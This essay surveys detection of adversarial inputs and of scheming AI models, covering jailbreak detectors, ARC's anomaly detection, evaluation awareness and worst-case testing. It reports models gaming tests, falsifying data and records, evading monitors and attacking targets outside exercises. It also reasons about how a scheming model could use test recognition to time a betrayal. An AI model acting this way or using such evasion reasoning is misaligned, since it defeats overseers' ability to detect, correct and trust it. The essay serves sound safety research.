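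Let *d* be a measure of the distance between inputs, such as the largest change to any pixel, and let *ε* be the furthest an attacker may move an input. Tramèr's detector *f* either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on an input *x* with true label *y* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered input *x′* within *ε* of *x*, it either answers *y* or rejects. Its robust risk is the share of natural inputs on which it fails this test:

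> Risk(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) is a wrong label for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

This averages over natural inputs, but uses the attacker's best available alteration of each one. The detector must also label *x* itself correctly, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

The theorem is that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and whose robust risk at distance *ε*/2 is no greater than the detector's at distance *ε*. Given a possibly altered input *x′*, the classifier works as follows:

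1. Run the detector on *x′*. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects *x′*, search all inputs within *ε*/2 of *x′* for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives to that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on an input *x*, and an attacker has moved *x* by at most *ε*/2 to *x′*. If the detector accepts *x′*, its label is correct, because *x′* is within *ε* of *x*. If it rejects *x′*, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because *x* is one and lies within *ε*/2 of *x′*. Any input the search finds is within *ε*/2 of *x′*, so by the triangle inequality it is within *ε* of *x*, and the detector must have labelled it correctly. The classifier is therefore correct under changes of up to *ε*/2 on every input where the detector is robust.

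An example on a number line shows why the distance is halved. Suppose the natural input is at 0 and belongs to class A. The detector answers "A" up to 1, rejects everything above 1 and up to 4, and answers "B" at 5, so it is robust at distance 4. If an attacker moves the input to 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4, and A is the only label it finds. If the attacker moves it to 3, the classifier searches from 1 to 5 and may return "B".

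Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. For example, if a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors (101 must contain an error) and correct one (101 was probably 111).

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance *ε*/2, one can build a detector that is robust at distance *ε* by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within *ε*/2. If an attacker alters an input by up to *ε* and the classifier mislabels the result, the point halfway back to the original is within *ε*/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is robust at *ε*/2, so the detector sees two different labels and rejects the altered input. The detector may also reject some natural inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

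### What the reduction implies for published detectors

The classifier in Tramèr's proof is generally too slow to use because it has to search every input near *x′*, which is intractable for a neural network. He uses the proof to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One published detector claimed 75% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 2.9, measured as straight-line distance between images. If this were true, there would be a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes of up to 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 30%.

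He examined 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get a cautious estimate of the total risk. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector's reported rates of 20%, 19% and 5% implied a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best known classifier reached 10% robust accuracy at half the distance.

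Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers tested their detectors against a fixed set of attacks and concluded that the detectors would resist all attacks. Researchers later broke many such detectors with attacks adapted to them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, reports a similar weakness in earlier detectors that monitor a language model's internal activity.

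Some designers had used adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. One such team built the detector with 56% accuracy, and it also reported good results on handwritten digits for changes of up to 8.9. That is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes this large could replace one digit with another, and no detector could reliably tell. An adaptive test therefore also needs an attack close to the strongest one possible.

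The reduction does not prove that any of these detectors fails. If unlimited computing time could make classifiers far more robust, a very slow but robust classifier would not be very surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computation does, and his construction needs no data beyond what the detector used.

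Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy, fit the theorem well. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of its range. A detector built by others reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255. With current techniques, letting a defence reject inputs seems to double the size of the changes it can withstand but bring little other benefit.

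The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and an attacker whose changes stay within a set distance. Carlini and colleagues point out that malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small, as long as the program still does its damage. Someone writing a jailbreak can likewise rewrite the whole prompt. The reduction gives no bound for detectors in those settings, but the detectors are no safer, because the attacker has more inputs to choose from.

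### A changing population of attackers

Many systems face thousands of attackers, most of whom copy attacks that have worked for others. The mix of attacks therefore changes gradually, and an operator might try to treat this change like any other distribution shift. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023.

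The harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten of these prompts a day, half the time favouring those with many votes and half the time those gaining votes fastest, to imitate novices and experienced users. They attached a different harmful request to each. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums. The changes in popularity were real, but much of the traffic was simulated from them.

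Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week, using its own classifications of the past week's prompts as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better.

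Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if the detector starts out accurate and the attacks change slowly, because any jailbreak it misses goes into the next training set as a harmless prompt. With correct labels from only the first week and monthly retraining after that, the detector caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, almost the same as with no retraining (95.5%). When all the labels were correct, it still caught 99.8%.

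To catch attacks unlike anything in the training data, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests a prompt's effect on the model. When the model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the prompt. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, which is worse than the retrained detector.

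The order reversed on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, with the monitor outperforming the retrained detector. Among the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. The detector's miss rate rose to around 90% only because the attacks were new, since neither kind targeted the detector.

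### When a population behaves like drift

An operator can treat a population of attackers as drift if their choice of attack does not depend on the detector's mistakes. Piet and colleagues explicitly assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. This was true of their data because they built the detector afterwards, so nobody in 2023 could have been trying to get past it. The votes showed which prompts worked against that year's chatbots. If the detector had been protecting those chatbots, users would presumably have voted for prompts that got past it, and the population would have been searching for its weaknesses even if most individuals were only copying prompts.

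*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption in its formal guarantees. Its method monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known source can explain the recent ones. It calculates a conformal p-value for each prompt against each known source and combines these values over a window of ten prompts. The paper proves a bound on false alarms while the prompts come from one known source. It also proves that the chance of detecting a new source approaches 1 as the window grows, if that source differs enough from every known one. The proofs require prompts from the same source to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the stream to be independent of the data used to set up the detector. An attacker who adjusts each prompt in response to the last verdict violates the requirement of independent draws from a fixed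 distribution.

In experiments that treated each of 11 attacks in turn as unknown, this detection method detected the new source in 45.8% of streams, and an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected it in 64.8%. Both rarely raised an alarm when the stream switched from one known source to another. Detection depended almost entirely on how far the new source was from the nearest known one, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 attacks. An adaptive attacker can choose that distance, whereas in a drifting population it is a matter of chance.

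New jailbreaks took weeks or months to spread in Piet and colleagues' data, so weekly retraining could keep up. But one person with access to the detector's verdicts might try hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, before the next retraining. Piet and colleagues also expect that a widely used jailbreak that escapes their monitor once will probably trigger it soon afterwards, when somebody else tries it with a different request. The defender gets no such second chance if an attacker needs to succeed only once and keeps the method private.

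Finally, the operator has to consider how much harm a single success can do. If 1,000 people each try a jailbreak and the detector misses 0.3% of attempts, about three will succeed. That may be acceptable if each success produces one offensive answer. If one success could do irreparable damage, the chance that at least one attempt gets through matters more, and it is about 95% even if the attempts are independent and nobody adapts.

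## What changes when the monitored model may be the adversary?

An outside attacker has to get something past the detector, but a monitored model is already past it and produces all the activity that the detector examines. This is harmless if the model has nothing to hide, but a scheming model is hiding its real goals.

| | Outside attacker | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | The inputs | The outputs, and possibly some of the internal activity |
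| Its part in the trusted set | None, unless it can corrupt the data | Its own past behaviour may make up the whole set |
| What it learns about the detector | The verdicts on its attempts | Whatever its training reveals |
| When it can act | When it can send a request | In any case it handles |
| What an alarm costs it | Often one account | Possibly its goal, if developers retrain it |

When an attacker changes an input, the network's activations follow from its ordinary workings, and the attacker has to guess or calculate what they will be. A scheming model computes them itself while deciding what to do. It doesn't follow that the model can make its activations look however it likes. People can choose their words but not which of their neurons fire, and a network may have equally little say over its own internals. (Training sets the weights, which raises the separate question of whether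 the training process should count as an adversary.)

The trusted set is a bigger problem. Mark Xu told Filan that his proposal assumes a clean set, in which the AI never does anything bad, though he allowed that people might dispute this. If the model is scheming, the set can be clean by every visible measure even though the model was looking for a chance to betray its developers in every case. Xu describes a model that keeps checking whether it could get away with murder and, in training, always finds that it couldn't.

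Testing is also harder. A tester can write examples of outside attacks or pay other people to write them, but examples of a model acting against its operators have to come from the model itself. A model that recognises the test won't supply any. The measured miss rate therefore covers only misbehaviour that the model produced during testing or that somebody planted.

An operator has some advantages over its own model that it lacks against an outsider. It holds the model's weights, can rerun the same case with small changes, and can switch the model off. A scheming model usually can't practise against the detector, since it may not get another attempt after its first failure. ARC suggests that if a detector flags a betrayal, the developers can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. This would not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody could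 tell what the right answer to the flagged case was.

### Reward-seeking models and scheming models

A model can work against its monitors without any long-term plan. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano writes that penalising bad behaviour in training may produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid the penalties. He thinks evidence from the last few years has made this look more likely. He describes current systems as "obsessively focused on their short-term goal" and expects that they would seize power only if it helped with their current task.

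A model with an ambitious goal in the real world would worry him more, although it might look better behaved. If it wanted developers to deploy it as widely as possible, it would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. If training happened to push a capable model towards such a goal, its test results would improve, so further training would reinforce the change and might make the model smarter without correcting its goals.

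A reward-seeking coding agent whose job is to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests if it expected nobody to notice. If the operator started monitoring the test files, the agent would either do the work honestly or look for a different way to cheat. A scheming agent might write correct code for a year, monitored or not, and then plant a flaw once the company depended on its work.

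A detector for reward-seeking models has to catch work that scores well because the model cheated. Testers can collect examples, because the model cheats whenever doing so raises its score, including in tests. But successful cheating can also fill the trusted set, and the detector would then learn to treat it as normal. For a scheming model, the detector may have to catch the model's only bad action, which resembles nothing else in its record.

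In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be understanding how an automated scorer worked. This fits the pursuit of a passing score better than a long-term plan, although the agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions.

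The distinction between reward-seeking and scheming models matters less as models become more capable. Christiano points out that when developers detect cheating, they regain control and retrain the model, so a model that tries to avoid penalties has a reason to prevent both the detection and the response. A very capable reward-seeking model might therefore try to take control, as a scheming one would. He says it is unclear whether more of today's training would produce models that robustly seek reward, but "quite possible" that developers will end up with one kind or the other.

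### Why a betrayal might look different from the inside

ARC's 2022 article on mechanistic anomaly detection gives a reason to hope that a detector could catch a scheming model as it defects. The example is again a video predictor that secretly wants paperclips. During training, the model's decision to answer honestly stays fixed, and its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary. When it defects, its answers vary with what is strategically useful, so a different mechanism explains them, even though the same parts of the network may be involved both times.

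A simplified version shows what the detector would measure. Let *b(x)* be what the model believes about a case *x*, and *s(x)* the answer that best serves its hidden goal. Its output is:

> f(x) = b(x) if it decides to be honest, and s(x) if it does not

Suppose the model rates how likely various plans are to be safe, and its ratings on the trusted set average 0.5. Since it was always honest there, its beliefs explain all the variation in its ratings. It then gives a rating of 0.9 to a plan that it believes has a 0.1 chance of being safe. This rating is 0.4 above the average, but the explanation from the trusted set predicts a rating 0.4 below it. The detector should raise an alarm, even though 0.9 is an ordinary rating.

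To do this, the detector has to find *b(x)* in the network and separate it from the answer. It would also raise the same alarm for some models with no hidden goal. ARC describes an honest predictor that infers that it may be inside a simulation and changes its predictions at key moments to match the simulators' expected actions. An operator would want to know about that model too, but the alarm wouldn't distinguish it from a model with a hidden goal.

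### Does a scheming model always act for its usual reason?

A serious objection to this argument is that a scheming model always follows the same policy of doing whatever best serves its long-term goal. That policy leads it to answer honestly in training and betray its developers later, so in one sense it does both for the same reason. Filan raised a version of this objection with Xu. If a detector describes reasoning generally enough that a model can learn chess or respond to a military coup without setting off an alarm, the description might also cover a model that is always waiting until it can take over.

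A narrower description causes the opposite problem. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth. The operator wants the AI to invent an extraordinary way to deflect it, but doesn't want the AI to notice that everyone is distracted and start a rebellion. Neither response appears in the trusted set, so a detector that flags anything new will flag both.

ARC's framework offers a partial answer, because its explanations must be in terms of the network's weights and inputs rather than its purposes. The claim that the model does what serves its goal doesn't by itself predict honest answers. The explanation must also include the fact that betrayal never looked worthwhile on the trusted set, which stops being true when the model betrays its developers. Xu gives the same kind of answer about the model that turns on its developers on day 50, when a check that always gave one result in training gives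 another.

But a real model's check might be less clear-cut than a date. Suppose the model estimates its chance of getting away with a betrayal and acts if the estimate exceeds 90%. Its estimates ranged from 0% to 30% on the trusted set, and today's is 95%. The check's yes-or-no result was constant on the trusted set and has now changed, which Xu would flag. Yet the model is also applying the same procedure to a larger number, and Xu said that a model adding larger numbers than it had seen in training should not set off an alarm. Without a settled definition of "explanation", nobody can say which description the detector would use.

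If the detector flags every constant that changes, many of its alarms will be false. Xu's example is a model that saw only dates before 2023 in training and then receives one from 2024. ARC considers such alarms more tolerable here than in the diamond example, where the AI has to be free to try new defences. When the concern is a possible betrayal, sending unusual cases to a person may be enough, depending on how many there are and whether the person can recognise a betrayal.

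The second part of the objection is that a scheming model may already have misbehaved in small ways that nobody noticed, in which case the trusted set contains the mechanism the detector is supposed to flag. ARC's proposed detector considers every explanation that accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the behaviour on the trusted set and raises an alarm if any of them fails to account for the new case. Suppose hidden sabotage accounts for one in 1,000 of the trusted cases. If *ε* is one in 10,000, every acceptable explanation has to include the sabotage, so the detector will treat more sabotage of the same kind as normal. If *ε* is one in 100, an explanation can leave the sabotage out and the detector will catch it, but it will also flag new cases produced by any harmless mechanism behind fewer than 1% of the trusted cases.

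A better definition of "explanation" would not fix this, because the fault is in the data. The operator could try to remove the sabotage, but a set diverse enough to prevent false alarms is also hard to check. However, a model that sabotages its training cases risks discovery, and the most cautious scheming model would leave no such traces. The two parts of the objection therefore apply most strongly to different models. Careless models contaminate the trusted set, so ARC's argument is most likely to hold for a careful model, which leaves the set clean.

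In 2026 Christiano described the aim with less reliance on the word "usual". He imagines a detector for a chess program that sometimes chooses to play badly. The detector would never report that the program isn't trying, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall in those games. For a takeover attempt, the operator would ask how likely it is that "something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident", and the estimate should jump when the attempt begins. This approach doesn't depend on whether the model's motive has changed, so the first part of the objection is much weaker. Christiano makes an exception for a takeover that an investigation would not uncover.

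This detector doesn't exist yet. Christiano says ARC cannot fully explain even the simplest networks it has studied, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The argument from beliefs and strategy is a good reason to look for a difference inside the network, but an operator who needs a detector now can't assume that the difference will show up in what they can measure.

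### Evidence that models recognise tests

Measurements indicate that models can often tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, but that they make many mistakes. Christiano's claim that AI systems are already "fully aware" when developers are evaluating them is stronger than these measurements support.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell a test from deployment is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 language models make this judgment about material from 13 benchmarks and from deployment, and reports AUROCs above 0.75. It also describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which nine leading models reached up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Because the models were asked, these figures don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted.

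Even an AUROC of 0.75 for telling tests from real use could be enough for a patient adversary, because it only needs to find a few cases that it can be confident are real. Suppose a model scores each case by how much it resembles real use, and the scores for tests and for real cases follow bell curves of equal width. If the model misbehaves only above a score that one test in 10,000 reaches, about 0.3% of real cases will also reach it. A thousand tests would have less than a 10% chance of catching the model once, while a service with a million real cases a day would give it nearly 3,000 opportunities in that time. The exact numbers depend on the extreme ends of the two curves, which an AUROC doesn't describe.

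A second method looks in a model's internal activity for signs that it distinguishes evaluation from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models using 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers computed the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt and used it to separate real users' messages from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each model but below chance at some layers.

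The models rarely mentioned the distinction. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had another language model look for any sign that the model knew it was being tested. Depending on the model, it found none in 93.9% to 99.8% of the answers. The internal measure also poorly predicted which answers would contain such a sign (rank correlation at most 0.19). An operator therefore can't conclude from a model's silence that it hasn't recognised the test. However, the internal measure may partly reflect differences in style and subject between test questions and users' messages.

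For the largest commercial models, most of the published evidence comes from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test designed to resemble real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent and kept each conversation up to the final turn. Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then each wrote a new ending, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

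OpenAI also checked how realistic the new endings were by asking a model to pick the real one from each pair. The model chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference. OpenAI considers this the more informative figure because the original traffic came from a different mix of models.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, spent three days examining a near-final version of Astra in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of the test in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting mentioned and 41.1% at the second-highest, where GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7%. Astra's rates were much higher than the 9.6% OpenAI found, which suggests that test design matters a great deal, since an obvious temptation is a clue that the model is being tested.

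Other developers see the same pattern. The AI company Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in its model Claude Mythos 5, and says the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model can recognise a test without having any reason to exploit it. Heidari and colleagues found the internal distinction in two models that had been trained only to predict text, not yet to behave as assistants. Tests have a recognisable style, and a good predictor of text will learn it. To show scheming, researchers would also need evidence that the model behaves well because it has recognised the test, and that it does so to serve a later goal.

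There is some evidence on the first of these. Anthropic suppressed an earlier model's internal representations of being tested. According to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it, with limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat easier to misuse in practice than its tests suggested. It also offered the innocent explanation that considering whether a request is a test may simply be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, in real use as well as in tests.

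In OpenAI's comparison, awareness of being tested didn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra produced 34 seriously misaligned actions and Sol produced 73. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but it can't rule out that a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, these results are weaker evidence about what it would do in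 the real world. The institute hadn't yet established whether this was the case, and it noted that other developers' models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

OpenAI looks for a more specific pattern that it calls oversight gaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Astra did this more often than Sol in some evaluations and less often in others. Another model identifies these cases by reading the written reasoning, which OpenAI acknowledges can't establish cause. A reward-seeking model would also game its graders, so even a well-founded finding of oversight gaming would not show that a model was scheming.

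Evidence of a longer-term goal is even scarcer. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model took such an action in the 54,218 tasks. However, the monitor depends on what the model writes, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes avoid detection. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they are evidence that it can do so but not that it wants to.

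Apollo's results show that a good test record can leave a model's alignment uncertain. In one of Apollo's environments, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still judged that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was aligned or that it was misaligned, because the model showed so much evaluation awareness and there was so little time for testing. A scheming model that usually knew it was being tested would produce a record like an honest model's.

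## When is average-case testing enough, and when is a worst-case guarantee needed?

Average-case testing is enough if later anomalies will resemble those in the tests and the operator can tolerate a few misses. If an adversary can choose the anomaly and a single miss could do irreparable harm, the detector needs a worst-case guarantee. The same test result can be strong evidence in the first situation and almost worthless in the second.

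### One test result and three sources of anomalies

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads invoices and pays them, and a detector that should flag any payment the agent ought not to make. Testers collect 3,000 bad payments, and the detector flags all of them. If its true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect score in *n* tests is:

> Pr[no misses] = (1 − m)^n

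To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, the testers set this probability to 5% and solve for *m*:

> m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The first approximation holds because ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m* when *m* is small, and the second because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and with 3,000 tests it gives a bound of 0.1%. If the true miss rate were any higher, the detector would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the testers can be 95% confident in the bound.

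A single miss in the 3,000 tests would have raised the bound to about 0.16%. A lack of independence between the tests can raise it more. If the tests were 30 invoices in 100 trivial variations each, and the detector treated all variations of an invoice alike, the testers would effectively have only 30 tests and a bound of about 10%.

Suppose bad payments come only from ordinary changes, such as smudged scans and suppliers who switch banks. If the next 10,000 bad payments resemble the tests, the company should expect at most ten misses, although at a miss rate of exactly 0.1% there is about a 5% chance of 16 or more. If the average mistake costs $500, the expected loss is at most $5,000, and the company may reasonably decide that average-case testing is enough.

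An outside attacker might send forged invoices. If the miss rate is 0.1% and the attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts of the kinds the testers tried, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To bring this below 1%, the company would need a miss rate of about 1 in 100,000, and the testers would need about 300,000 tests without a miss to show it. Even then, the bound would apply only to the kinds of payment the testers sampled, and not to forgeries chosen by an attacker who can search for the detector's mistakes.

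Finally, the agent itself might steal. Testers can stage thefts or instruct the agent to commit them, but the bound then applies only to thefts of that kind. A scheming agent that recognised the tests would not steal on its own initiative during them. Three million staged thefts would lower the bound to one in a million, but the bound still wouldn't cover thefts the agent chose to commit.

### Reasons to assume the worst

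Not everyone who asks for a worst-case guarantee has an adversary in mind. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguished several reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as possible. He thought alignment researchers often confused these reasons, and he had just noticed himself doing it.

The reason for a worst-case guarantee that applies most directly to detectors is that something is optimising against you. In Shlegeris's example, ten smart people check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden dangers. Even though only a small share of possible actions would be disastrous, the reviewers can't rely on those odds, because the AI is looking for a disastrous action that they will miss. If they rule out only some of its strategies, they haven't made much progress.

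A different reason is that most of the available options may be bad, even though nobody is trying to pick a bad one. Shlegeris applies this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. Some researchers argue that SGD is more likely to find a deceptive model than a robustly aligned one. But SGD doesn't select models for being harmful, so for dangerous models "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". If half of the models SGD could produce were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

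The same one-in-1,000 failure rate can mean very different risks, depending on whether chance or an adversary selects the case. Suppose one in 1,000 of the models that training might produce is scheming. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the risk of getting a scheming model is 0.1%. Now suppose that a scheming model has 1,000 ways to steal and the detector misses one of them. If the model can work out which one, the risk of undetected theft is 100%.

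Both kinds of reasoning can apply to the same system. If the invoice agent has a 0.1% chance of being a schemer, and a schemer would always find the gap, then the chance of an undetected theft is 0.1%. The operator needs an average to estimate whether there is an adversary, and a worst case to decide what the adversary would do. (Nobody knows the real figure for the first part.)

Shlegeris's other reasons mostly concern where to direct effort:

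- **Generality.** Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier situations.
- **Marginal impact.** Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, *p*, is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty. A little extra progress then raises it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 1% or 99%. People who think catastrophe unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. Those who think it likely should do the opposite.
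- **Many small risks.** Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but thinks there may be 100 equally plausible scenarios. If each had an independent 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 63%.
- **Overconfidence.** People tend to be too optimistic about their plans in general, a point Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt.

How to answer someone who calls a scenario far-fetched depends on why the scenario is being considered. If an adversary is searching for actions to take, the strangeness of an action is weak evidence that it won't occur, and the critic has to show that there is no adversary or that it couldn't find such an action. If the concern is what SGD will produce, the two sides should argue about how common bad models are. Someone who wants a worst-case guarantee, as a cryptographer does, can agree that the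 scenario is unlikely and design for it anyway.

A detector's specification should explain why it assumes a particular adversary. Suppose it assumes an all-knowing attacker only to make the proof more general. If the proof fails, the detector may still work well against every attacker it will face.

### Does training optimise against the detector?

Developers reward models that appear to behave well, and a scheming model can appear to behave very well. Training may therefore favor dangerous models, whereas Shlegeris's distinction assumes that it selects neither for nor against them.

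Suppose one candidate model in 1,000 is scheming, the rest are merely flawed, and developers keep only the candidates that show no faults in testing. If every scheming model passes and 1% of the others do, about 9% of the models that pass will be scheming. This is only an analogy, because real training gradually adjusts one model instead of selecting among many. It suggests that Shlegeris is right to ask how common bad models are, but that the relevant figure is their share of the models left after selection.

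Even an imperfect detector can reverse this effect. If it catches 90% of the scheming models that passed and developers discard the ones it flags, the scheming share falls from 9% to about 1%. If developers instead adjust a model's weights to lower its anomaly score, training searches for a low-scoring model, much as an attacker searches for a low-scoring input. It may find an honest model, or a dishonest one that the detector can't recognise. SGD still has no goal of its own, but earlier test results no longer show how well the detector will do.

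The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) argues that researchers may learn about nature from samples but shouldn't learn about a model that way, because SGD has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and "quite possibly to fool us", while nothing has optimised nature to do this. The author says that he doesn't speak for all of ARC.

ARC wants methods that never assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. The article illustrates this with the share of whole numbers below 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers qualify, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's alternative starts from a general argument that the share should be about half, and treats the result for one number as no evidence about any other. The 1,000 results then change the estimate only for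 the numbers checked, which moves the overall figure from 50% by about two millionths of a percentage point. By this standard, 3,000 successful tests of the invoice detector provide no evidence about any other case.

This standard can't apply to everything. The article points out that no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so somebody has to measure it. This divides the calculation in two:

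> Pr[harm] = sum over x of p(x) × h(x)

Here *p(x)* is how often input *x* occurs, and *h(x)* is the chance that the model does harm when it receives *x*. Researchers can estimate *p(x)* from samples, but they have to work out *h(x)* from the model itself. Suppose an analysis of the invoice agent showed that it would steal only when an invoice exceeded $1 million and the approving manager was away. If the company's records showed that both conditions held for one in 50,000 invoices, the risk would be one theft per 50,000 invoices. A random test of 3,000 invoices would have only about a 6% chance of including such a case.

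The article makes an exception for data poisoning, where an attacker plants misleading examples. The same problem arises if the attacker writes the invoices, because past records then don't show what the agent will receive.

Nobody can yet do the other half of the calculation for a large model. ARC's rule is also stricter than most operators need, since a model does not conceal its ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a smudged digit. The rule is appropriate for behaviour that training would have rewarded the model for concealing.

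### The builder–breaker method

Researchers who want a method that works in the worst case can't test it on every case. ARC instead tries to find the worst case by argument, using the builder–breaker method, in which one side proposes a solution and the other describes a plausible situation in which it fails. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, apply it to the diamond in the vault, in a version where an AI also controls the vault's defences. One round goes as follows:

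1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Developers add a second output to the model that predicts the camera images (the predictor). This output, called the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't judge.
2. The breaker describes a test case. The predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net (a network of variables linked by probabilities), but they use different variables. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while the human thinks about whether the diamond is in the vault.
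3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in this case. This is a "direct translator", which uses the predictor's variables to work out where the diamond is.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. This is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the AI's actions.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible. If this succeeds, the breaker has to find another case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

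The two reporters give identical answers on every training scene if the people labelling the scenes make no mistakes, so no number of tests on such scenes can distinguish them. But if the AI's plan replaces the diamond with a fake that would fool any human viewer, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the training data better than the direct translator does.

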